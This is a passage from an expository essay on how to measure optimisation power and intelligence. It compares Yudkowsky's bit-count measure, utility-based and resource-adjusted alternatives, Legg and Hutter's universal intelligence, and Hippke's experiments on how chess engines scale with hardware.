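A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a system achieves the second best of three equally likely outcomes. It scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

Utilities are numbers that express the size of these differences. Economists infer them from choices between gambles. If you are indifferent between having B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, your utility for B is halfway between your utilities for A and C. Like temperatures, utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit. Doubling them all, or adding 5 to each, changes none of your choices, so it shouldn't change your optimisation power.

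Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a measure that uses utilities and survives such changes. They took the worst possible outcome as zero. They then replaced the share of *probability* in Yudkowsky's formula with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. (Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability.)

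If four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 3 and 4, the best one provides 4 of the total 8, or half, so achieving it scores 1 bit. Doubling all the utilities gives 8 out of 16, which is still 1 bit.

However, they rejected this measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. They wrote that adding an impossible catastrophe could make the score as low as one likes, but under their formula the score rises. If we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the best outcome's share becomes 1,004 out of 4,008, which scores almost exactly 2 bits. This is Yudkowsky's original score, so adding a sufficiently bad impossible outcome makes the utilities irrelevant. The objection still holds, since an impossible event shouldn't double the score. The measure also fails on the case that prompted it, the second best of three outcomes,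 which always scores zero because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects utilities with bits in another way. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". Wentworth imagines a code that would be efficient if the world were already as the agent wants it. If the agent wants a house, this code gives a world with a house a shorter description than a world with only a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

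Wentworth proved that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of the outcome's description under a suitable code. One way to construct such a code is to give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, with shorter descriptions for more probable outcomes. Suppose the only outcomes are a pile of lumber, with a utility of 0, and a house built from it, with a utility of 3. Their probabilities are then 1/9 and 8/9, and their descriptions take about 3.17 and 0.17 bits, so building the house shortens the description by 3 bits.

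MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that the saving is just the gain in utility. If we double the utilities to 0 and 6, the saving doubles to 6 bits, although the builder and the house are the same. Wentworth had himself noted that utilities can be rescaled freely. His result may still be useful for his aim of finding a better theoretical basis for talking about goals, but it doesn't provide a fixed unit for comparing agents.

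### Six reasonable requirements

Three months later, in *Optimisation Measures*, the same two researchers listed what a good measure should do. It compares the outcomes that would occur by default with those that occur after an action:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should not change the score.
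- Adding the same amount to every utility should not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should always score higher.
- If an agent chooses at random between two actions, its score should be the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is.

They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", meaning it should offer some insight beyond expected utility and shouldn't depend on things like impossible catastrophes.

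They proved that any measure that meets the first six requirements is just expected utility with a particular zero and unit. For example:

OP = (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

Here u(x₁) and u(x₂) are the utilities of two reference outcomes, the first better than the second, which fix the unit much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the degree Celsius. The proof starts from the last requirement, which implies that the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. By the fifth requirement, these averages must rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit.

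Only the part about the six requirements is a theorem, although the researchers describe all of this as an impossibility. Nobody has defined "interesting" mathematically, and a well-chosen unit might still produce something new. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result "moderately strong evidence" that one of the six requirements must be dropped.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of them. One of their examples has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, and two possible actions:

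| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The middle outcome for certain | The best or the worst, with equal chances |
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Average optimisation power | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |

The safe action is better by the agent's own standards, but the risky one has more optimisation power on average. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why this kind of failure is hard to avoid. Suppose one agent achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. We can't tell from a ranking alone which agent did better. If there are four equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99, but comparing them this way treats bits as utilities. The best outcome is worth 2, the second best 1, the third about 0.4 and the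 fourth nothing, and these values come from the default distribution, not from anything the agents want.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. In *Optimization* he wrote that judging a mind by uncertain outcomes requires knowing its utilities. An observer can then rank the mind's possible *plans* by expected utility and count how many are at least as good as the one it chose. The safe action would outrank the risky one, and rescaling the utilities would not change the ranking. But the observer would need a default distribution over plans and a prediction of each plan's results. Yudkowsky warned that an observer who predicts less well than the mind will underestimate it.

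Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement instead. In his proposal, which *Optimisation Measures* develops, an action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have raised expected utility as much. An agent that demolishes a city to open a jar gets credit only for the change needed to open the jar. The researchers measure this size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express in bits how far apart two probability distributions are.

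Garrabrant's version meets the other five requirements and seems the most promising of these repairs, but it can give oddly high scores. Suppose a good outcome has a 50% chance by default. By the researchers' formula, an action that raises this to 75% scores 0.2 bits, but one that makes it certain scores infinity. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would reduce the second score to 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's figure.

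The two researchers doubted their own project. They wrote that utilities may already be the right measure of optimisation, or that the right measure may need only a ranking, as Alex Altair has argued. They also worried that they were copying the form of Shannon's theory without a use in mind, whereas Shannon wanted to know how much a telephone line could carry, and engineers could check his answers.

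*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimiser's power as an input, k, rather than measuring it from results. It represents the optimiser as a rule that takes the default distribution over outcomes, the agent's values and k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change, and as k grows, probability concentrates on outcomes the agent values highly.

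The paper requires this concentration as well as a rise in the average value, because either could happen without the other. An optimiser could raise the average by adding a tiny chance of something extremely good, even if the world would still almost certainly be worthless. It could also make a good outcome almost certain but lower the average by adding a tiny chance of something terrible. These requirements are useful for proving what happens as AI systems become more powerful, but they don't provide a way to find k for any actual system.

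### What would have happened otherwise?

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that Yudkowsky's score depends too much on the surroundings. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if we only count possible states of the world, a person who gets one scores the same in both places. A default distribution can correct this. If a person who did nothing would end up with a taco one time in a thousand in Berkeley and one in a billion in the desert, the scores are about 10 bits and 30 bits. But we then have to find those probabilities, and the reader thought this was the entire problem, since those probabilities already measure how hard the task is.

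Another reader objected that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understood an agent perfectly would find nothing it did surprising, so they would never count it as an optimiser. Altair replied that the relevant surprise is that of someone who believes no optimiser is present. Knowing how Deep Blue works makes its victory less surprising, but doesn't change what would have happened without Deep Blue.

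Altair's reply works well when we can easily imagine the system's absence. The observer should use everything they know about the surroundings but nothing about the agent. For example, if a timer would have switched off a lamp anyway, an observer who knows about the timer will correctly award zero bits to a person who switches it off.

Chess shows how hard it can be to imagine what would happen without the intelligence being measured. If Deep Blue had done nothing in its match against Kasparov, it would have lost every game on time. Its default chance of winning a game was zero, so any win would score infinitely many bits, as would a beginner's win over another beginner.

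We could avoid this by comparing Deep Blue with a reference player, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests for agents in general. A program that chose legal moves at random would almost never beat Kasparov, so a win would still score many bits. If a decent club player would beat him in one game in a million, a win scores 20 bits, and if another grandmaster would beat him in one game in eight, it scores 3 bits. None of these reference players is uniquely correct.

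People seem to use themselves as the reference player. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observed that we give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to us, however hard a chimpanzee or a snail would find them. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. A machine that had improved from the level of a snail to that of a chimpanzee would still have failed at everything those people found easy.

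*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the complaint about observers further, arguing that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is because any such figure only expresses how well some formal model fits the system. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards a goal. It accepts that this measure is relative but doesn't treat that as disqualifying, noting that information is also relative because it depends on what the receiver expected.

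The comparison with information is fair, but engineers can usually agree on what a receiver expects because they can count how often each symbol occurs, whereas nobody can count how often Kasparov would have lost to a reference player he never faced. We know without calculating that a win will score at least as high as a draw, and a draw at least as high as a loss, whichever reference player we choose. The bits add the size of the gaps between these results, which changes with the reference player.

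## Should results be divided by the resources used?

Suppose we had agreed on a reference player and could count a system's results in bits. Yudkowsky originally proposed dividing those bits by the resources the system used. Memory, processing power and bandwidth would then count against a system, as lines of code did for Dijkstra. In October 2008, after criticism from Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving", though he still thought the measure had to account for resources somehow.

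### Why the cost has to count

One reader of *Effortless Technique*, the essay in which Yudkowsky first told the workshop story, disagreed even with that. The reader wrote that two agents are equally intelligent if they accomplish the same task, even if one uses more memory and the other more styrofoam peanuts.

A measure that ignored the resources used would give the highest possible score to exhaustive search, such as the program that checks every arrangement of a Rubik's cube. Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* argued over whether Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, has this fault. One pointed out that the formula has no term for time. Another replied that time affects the score through the outcome: if somebody is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search takes longer, it will score zero. The critic objected that ten minutes of exhaustive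 search and ten years of it would then get different scores. The defender accepted this, and said the score measures a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply. It fails only as a measure of an algorithm alone.

The defender seems to be right, but people often want to know about the algorithm alone. If a laboratory's new system scores 20 bits more than its old one, the laboratory may have found a better method or just bought a bigger computer, and the score is the same either way. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed separating *power* from *effort*. Power is what we observe when we live among other minds and care only about their effects on the world. Effort is the amount of resources the search uses, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the resources used in each.

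Yudkowsky wanted to count effort mainly because natural selection would otherwise look at least as clever as human engineers, even though it used billions of years and 10⁴⁴ experiments.

### Forty bits and eighty bits

Yudkowsky gave a counterexample to his own ratio in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion floating-point operations. Another gets 80 bits from two trillion, on the same kind of problem and with the same preferences. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they score the same. Yudkowsky thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed.

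Two minds can score the same number of bits per unit of resources and still achieve very unequal results. Only about one outcome in 1.1 trillion would match a 40-bit result, while about one in 1.2 × 10²⁴ would match an 80-bit result. A mind that scores 80 bits with twice the resources of a 40-bit mind has found an outcome about a trillion times rarer.

The difference between the two minds is clearer when they are compared with blind guessing. If you pick n outcomes at random and keep the best, only about one in n of all possible outcomes will be at least as good, so you score about log₂ n bits. More precisely, the average for large n is log₂ n + 0.83 when there are very many possible outcomes.

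| Random tries | Average score of the best one | Bits per million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 10,800 |
| 1 million | 20.8 bits | 20.8 |
| 1 billion | 30.7 bits | 0.031 |
| 1 trillion | 40.7 bits | 0.00004 |

If making and checking a guess took one operation, the 40-bit mind would have done no better than a random guesser given the same trillion operations.

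The guessing method is the same in every row, yet the ratio falls about 35-billionfold from top to bottom. Judged by this ratio, guessing once and stopping would count as the most intelligent way to guess.

The same thing happens with any method whose results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a debate about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, in which the pessimists argue that such returns are normal. They say that for most interesting tasks in computer science, you have to multiply the computing power to gain a fixed amount of performance, so an amount of work w returns only log(w). The opposing argument is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Wherever the pessimists are right,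 dividing results by resources will favour whichever system stops soonest.

### Subtracting what chance would earn

One alternative is to subtract instead of dividing. What follows is a calculation made here for comparison, not a measure that Yudkowsky or Hanson proposed. It takes the bits a system achieved and subtracts what random search would have earned on the same budget:

Surplus = bits achieved − log₂ n

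Here n is the number of random tries the budget allows, and I have left out the small constant 0.83. At one operation per try, the 40-bit mind has a surplus of 40 − 39.9 = 0.1 bits, and the 80-bit mind has a surplus of 80 − 40.9 = 39.1 bits. A random guesser has a surplus of about zero however long it guesses, as we would want.

A real try would take more than one operation. If each try takes 1,000 operations, the two surpluses rise to 10.1 and 49.1 bits, but the gap between them is still 39 bits. We can therefore rank two systems on the same task without knowing exactly how many operations a try takes.

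The surplus means that a random guesser would need about 2^39.1, or 600 billion, times the 80-bit mind's budget to do as well. Chis-Ciure and Levin use nearly the same measure for living things, and on their base-10 scale the 80-bit mind would score about 11.8. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) similarly defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across many kinds of problem.

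However, subtraction barely penalizes the use of resources. Each doubling of the resources used lowers the score by one bit, so natural selection's 10⁴⁴ experiments lower its score by only about 146 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that natural selection has produced an organism that scores a million bits, while an engineer has used a million experiments to produce a machine that scores 1,000. After subtraction, natural selection scores 999,854 bits and the engineer 980. Division reverses the ranking, giving the engineer a thousandth of a bit per experiment and natural selection 10⁻³⁸.

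So division gives the answer Yudkowsky wanted about natural selection and the wrong one about the 40-bit and 80-bit minds, while subtraction does the reverse. A formula in between would require deciding how many bits to deduct for a tenfold increase in resources, and neither example settles that.

Random guessing is also only one possible baseline. On a smooth slope, for instance, natural selection moves downhill by small changes, while a person can work out the steepness and curvature and leap most of the way. Both do far better than guessing. If we instead subtracted what small steps would achieve, natural selection's surplus would shrink to almost nothing, and the person would keep only the advantage of leaping.

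### A rock, a calculator and a printing loop

Dividing by the resources used can give misleading scores when those resources are close to zero. Yudkowsky objected to any metric that made him "dumber than a rock", but his own ratio may seem to do so, because a rock uses no computing power. In *Effortless Technique* he explained that something could achieve its goals without computing either because it doesn't care what happens or because somebody has defined its goal as whatever was going to happen anyway.

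The rock scores about zero in both cases. If it is indifferent, every outcome is as good as the actual one, so its score is −log₂ 1, which is zero. If its goal is to stay where it is, it would very probably have done that by default, so its score is again close to zero. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the ratio can't rank the rock, but it doesn't rank it first either.

A mousetrap is more of a problem because it performs no operations. It catches mice that would otherwise have got away, so it scores some bits, and its bits per operation are infinite. We could count its steel and the energy in its spring as resources, but then we would have to decide how many operations a gram of steel is equivalent to.

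The choice of resource to divide by also matters. Richard Kennaway, commenting on a repost by MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested that a numerical measure ought to be a rate in bits per second. He then saw the problem that a faster clock would raise the score, even though a desk calculator running a billion times faster would be no more intelligent.

Suppose a calculator gives one correct ten-digit answer per second. If the digits would otherwise have been random, it scores about 33 bits per second, and a billionfold speed-up raises the score to 33 billion. Dividing by operations instead of seconds removes the effect of the speed-up, because the faster calculator still needs as many operations for each answer. But time matters to someone who has to dodge a falling tree, and a count of operations doesn't show how much of the work was done in parallel.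 A million computers that make one guess each finish in the time of a single guess, although together they do as much work as one computer that makes a million guesses in a row. One critic of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure ignored both the number of trials and how many had to happen one after another.

A system can also look efficient because most of the work happened earlier. By 2008 there was a program that played provably perfect checkers. Suppose that solving such a game takes a trillion operations, after which the program needs only 1,000 per match to look up its moves. Counting the work of solving the game, it uses about a trillion operations per match if it plays once, but only about 2,000 if it plays a billion times. The program and its moves are the same in both cases, so its efficiency depends on how many matches we expect it to play, or on whether we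 count the earlier work at all. Yudkowsky suggested instead measuring how much prior cognitive optimisation a result requires, which would count the earlier work, but he gave no way to measure it.

Results can be as misleading as resources. Someone on a mailing list proposed rating intelligence by output relative to resource use, with both adjusted for what was scarce or needed. Mahoney replied with a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever, which produces a lot of text using few resources. He added that we can't define which output is useful once it is beyond our own level of intelligence, so we have to rely on tests by systems more complex than one brain. He knew of two such systems, the economy, which measures intelligence in dollars, and evolution, which measures it in descendants.

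Legg and Hutter observed that if success were measured by number of offspring, as in the evolutionary test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The economic test is more promising, and economists already have methods for relating a process's inputs to its outputs.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by the resources used "makes little sense", and that he should think about a production function instead. In economics, a production function describes how output depends on the amounts of several inputs. A bakery's output, for example, depends on its flour, its ovens and its bakers' hours. An economist would ask how many more loaves an extra oven would yield if the flour and bakers' hours stayed the same, and do likewise for the other inputs, rather than judge the bakery by loaves per kilogram of flour alone. These rates of change are the function's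 partial derivatives.

An invented example shows what the ratio leaves out. A program called Hare scores 20 bits, plus one more for every doubling of its operations. A program called Tortoise starts at zero and gains two bits for every doubling.

| Operations | Hare | Tortoise |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| About 1 million | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| About 1 billion | 50 bits | 60 bits |

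A comparison at only one budget could show Hare ahead, Tortoise ahead or the two equal, depending on the budget. The two functions explain all three results. Hare has some useful knowledge built in but gains no more from extra operations than a random guesser would. Tortoise starts with no knowledge built in but searches much better.

As one of Yudkowsky's readers noted, his example of two minds doesn't show how the 40-bit mind would do with two trillion operations, or the 80-bit mind with one trillion.

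Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative also divides a little extra output by a little extra resource, and asked whether that was so much less naive than dividing the totals. He was right about a derivative at a single point. After a million operations, one more operation adds about 1.4 millionths of a bit to Hare's score and 2.9 millionths to Tortoise's, and neither number is a sensible measure of intelligence. But Hanson recommended the whole function, which contains far more information than either kind of ratio.

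Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that the inputs and outputs of thinking don't come in interchangeable units. One kilogram of flour is as good as another, and two loaves of bread are worth about twice as much as one, but two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He asked how well someone has done, and how much resource they have used, when they draw on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay.

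Economists usually combine unlike goods by adding up their market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. Prices are even less useful for measuring how smart a whole economy is, because they are part of what we are trying to judge. A more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently.

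A similar problem arises when we value resources by how a single AI trades them off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-run AI should divide its computing power so that moving a little from one task to another would bring no gain. Expected utility then serves as a common measure of value within the AI. But an outside observer can't assume that the AI is well run. If it treats one unit of RAM as worth two units of processing, perhaps RAM really is twice as valuable, or perhaps the AI is bad at using its processor.

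Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts. He noted that in real life a chess player could grab the opponent's queen off the board. A production function for chess games won under the rules would leave out this shortcut, and the economist would have to notice that the player had changed the task.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could write a production function for an arbitrary mind, and Hanson did not claim it would be easy. He said the hard part was to group many different tasks and inputs into a few categories, and then to decide which inputs counted as "intelligence". He thought it pretty hard to work out how output varies with IQ even among people, whose brains are so similar. Yudkowsky added that figures for the market value of IQ apply only to differences among humans, and would not tell us, for example, what to pay a chimpanzee to run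 a hedge fund.

But most of these objections count against the ratio as well. Dividing by "total resources" requires adding RAM to processing, which Yudkowsky said we had no good way to do. A production function can at least keep them separate. Where the task is fixed and the main input is computation, which Yudkowsky agreed is interchangeable on modern machines, we can run a program at several compute budgets and plot the results.

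Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He wrote that he had said "divide by resources" only to have some measure of efficiency, and that it was a qualitative way of telling people to "pay attention to resources used".

The reader who had defined resources by their other possible uses doubted that an agent should always try to be efficient, even in that loose sense. A machine whose only aim is to prove one theorem by the end of the year has no reason to have electricity left over when it finishes. Dividing its results by the electricity it used would therefore reflect our priorities rather than how well the machine pursued its aim.

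### Ranking only some pairs

Yudkowsky's fallback was a partial ordering. One natural way to define it precisely is to rank one system above another if its results are at least as good, it uses no more of any resource, and it is strictly better on at least one of these counts. This avoids having to decide how many bytes equal one operation, or how many bits of achievement either is worth.

The drawback is that most pairs of systems go unranked. Suppose we compare systems on results, memory, processing and sensory input. If these four figures varied independently, one system would get better results with less of all three resources in only one pair out of eight. In practice the share is probably smaller, because systems that get better results often use more of all three.

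The 40-bit and 80-bit minds are such a pair. The 80-bit mind gets better results but uses more operations, so the ordering doesn't rank them, even though Yudkowsky suspected that the 80-bit mind was better designed. With software, we can often find out which ranks higher by testing both at the same budget. If the 80-bit mind still got more than 40 bits from one trillion operations, it would rank above the other at that budget. IQ tests similarly give everyone equal time and forbid calculators, instead of dividing each person's score by the resources they used.

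Comparing systems at equal budgets doesn't always produce a ranking either. Hare does better than Tortoise below a million operations and worse above that, so neither is better overall. Leaving them unranked is correct, because the right choice between them depends on the budget.

Nobody can run the test on natural selection and human engineers, because it would take billions of years. Most people would share Yudkowsky's confidence that the engineers would win, but this is an untested judgment.

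In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky kept efficiency in his definition of intelligence but did not divide results by the resources used. Under this definition, intelligence improves when a system hits a narrower target, does so with less computation, and uses strategies that work in a wider range of domains. He gave no formula for weighing these improvements against each other. He also warned that the definition might not suit arguments about self-improving AI, where it may be wiser to use observable quantities.

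### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence with a single number, and they did so by leaving out the resources an agent uses. They informally defined intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game or task fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

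The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The sign Σ means we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

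Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the 10-bit environment and none elsewhere scores 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in the two simpler environments and none in the hardest scores 0.078, about 80 times as much. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

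The formula has no term for memory or computation, and because the agent and the environment take turns, the environment doesn't change while the agent computes its next move. An agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that fits its observations and every future that might follow from its actions. No computer could run this exhaustive search. AIXI's score can't exceed 1 and it needs unlimited computation, so it would score zero by Yudkowsky's ratio.

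One resource, data, does affect the result, though. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure rewards agents that learn from it quickly. In one environment, the reward for the right action is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that needs ten rounds to work out what to do has missed 99.9% of the reward. The measure therefore depends on how well an agent uses its observations, which come in through its senses, but not on how much it computes.

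*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the agent with the lowest score, AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same reasoning to get as little reward as possible. The twins would be equally intelligent if measured by memory and processing. The work also notes that the weights can be chosen so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half, which makes random behaviour the reference point, much as in the subtraction above.

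That freedom to choose weights is also a weakness. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out a real system's score either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the definition's major downside and develops a usable version.

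To make a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time then counts as much as adding one bit to the program, the same trade-off as in random search. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to grade letter puzzles for an intelligence test. Continuing a, d, g, j (with m) has a complexity of 9, and continuing a, a, z, c, y, e, x (with g) has a complexity of 12. But the measure counts the running time of the program that generates the puzzle, so the person or machine solving it can still use any amount of computation.

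### Putting resources back into the formula

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) adapts Legg and Hutter's definition in two steps. The first, "pragmatic general intelligence", is an agent's average performance over a range of goals and environments, weighted by how likely each one is. The weights don't have to favour simplicity, so they can reflect the world in which people or practical AI systems operate. The second, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also divides performance on each goal by the computational resources the agent used to achieve it.

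Suppose an easy goal and a hard goal are equally likely. A small agent achieves the easy goal with one unit of resources and always fails at the hard one. A large agent achieves the easy goal with 10 units and the hard one with 1,000.

| | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the easy goal | 1, using 1 unit | 1, using 10 units |
| Performance on the hard goal | 0 | 1, using 1,000 units |
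| Average performance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average performance per unit | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The large agent scores twice as high as the small one when resources are ignored, but only a tenth as high when results are divided by the resources used. More worryingly, if the large agent could no longer achieve the hard goal, its efficient score would fall by only 1%. Hard goals usually take a lot of resources, so this kind of measure gives them little weight even when they are the ones we care about.

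In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into one quantity for simplicity. This brings back the problem of exchange rates, and saving one resource can easily waste another. For example, when Yudkowsky was young, he tried to move efficiently by moving his limbs in straight lines as fast as possible. The sudden starts and stops took effort, and keeping his hand on a straight line forced his elbow and shoulder through strange curves.

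*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids part of this problem by counting energy as the only resource. It replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, weights each by difficulty, and adds up how well the system does on them. The score measures the algorithm and its hardware together, as the defender of Yudkowsky's measure in bits had recommended.

Suppose the list has an easy task with a weight of 1 and a hard task with a weight of 3. A 10-watt system that can do only the easy task uses 10 watts per point. A 100-watt system that can do both uses 25 watts per point. The small system looks two and a half times as efficient, and it is the better choice for someone with thousands of easy tasks. But ten of the small systems, which together use as much power as the large one, still can't do the hard task.

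## Does more hardware make an AI system more capable?

An AI system given ten times the hardware might do a hard task that ten copies of the original system couldn't. Chess is a good way to test the effect of extra hardware because researchers can run the same program at different speeds and have the two versions play each other.

Chess organisations express players' strength in Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is d points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

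1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 70 points gives an expected score of 60%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

In August 2020 Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published an experiment titled *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, limited the number of positions it could examine, and played it in 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs.

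The chess program Stockfish 8 played at about 3000 Elo with the computing power of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997. Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue that year, had a rating of about 2850. Stockfish 8 fell to his level only at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 486 processor from 1994.

This undermines Moravec's check of his brain estimate against Deep Blue, which assumed that chess at this level takes about 3 million MIPS, 44,000 times as much as 68 MIPS. If 68 MIPS is enough, Kasparov's brain played chess with an efficiency of at most about one in 1.5 million, rather than one in 30.

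Hippke repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving the computation 12 times. The table gives every third step, so each row uses one eighth of the computation of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 21 |
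| 273,000 | 3030 | 70 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 105 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 271 |

More computation always helped the chess program, but it helped far more when the program had little to begin with. The doubling at the bottom of the table added 335 points, enough for an 87% score against the slower version, while the one at the top added 14, enough for 52%. Hippke played only 100 games to get the figure of 14, so it could easily be off by that much, but the overall pattern is clear. The gain of 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often cite is true only in the middle of the table. Where the gains begin to shrink depends on the program. Houdini 3, an older one, still gained 70 points from a doubling at about four million positions per move, roughly four times the number at which Stockfish 8 gained that much.

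In the second experiment, Hippke replaced MIPS with direct measurements of positions per second, and the date of the hardware needed to match Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. The published measurements seem to allow an earlier date. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke used to set the ratings. Stockfish 8 rates about 2980 when it examines that many positions per move. The comparison with Kasparov is loose because the ratings come from games between programs, but Stockfish 8 needs only about 80,000 positions per move to reach his rating, while Deep Blue examined 200 million every second.

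Extra memory helped much less than extra speed. In a third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reports that changing the amount of RAM moves Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Endgame tables, which store the correct play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, add about 50 points, less than a typical doubling of speed. They take up 140 terabytes, more than Moravec's estimate for the whole human brain.

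A program may still not run at all without enough memory. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, reached 3000 Elo on a slow processor with about twice the computation of Stockfish 8, but its larger networks may not run on some older machines. Very slow computers limit every program. Hippke remarked that nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the algorithms, and found that the advantage of modern methods shrank on processors from the 386 era.

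### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Hippke also ran old programs on new machines to compare the contributions of hardware and programming. Rebel 6.0, from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a recent version of Stockfish. Losing every game doesn't show how much weaker a program is, so Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years.

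The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 version. With eight times as much, it gained 189 rating points. The 2021 version was rated 379 points higher than the 2013 version on an independent list and 631 points higher in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because they set the program against its earlier versions. Since 189 is half of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms for the rest.

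This probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps appear to compare the two versions at equal speed, so they leave out what faster processors added. If so, the total improvement is the gap plus 189 points, and hardware's share is 33% by the independent list and 23% by the team's tests. Counting doublings in speed gives a similar share of about 38%, because better methods were worth a 32-fold speed-up (five doublings) and better processors an eightfold one (three doublings).

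None of these percentages would hold for chess in general. Hippke tested only fast games, and a doubling adds anywhere from 14 to 335 points depending on how many doublings came before it. New hardware also adds less if the programmer has already improved the method. Both hardware and method clearly made chess programs stronger, but method contributed more over these eight years.

### FLOPs as a local unit of intelligence

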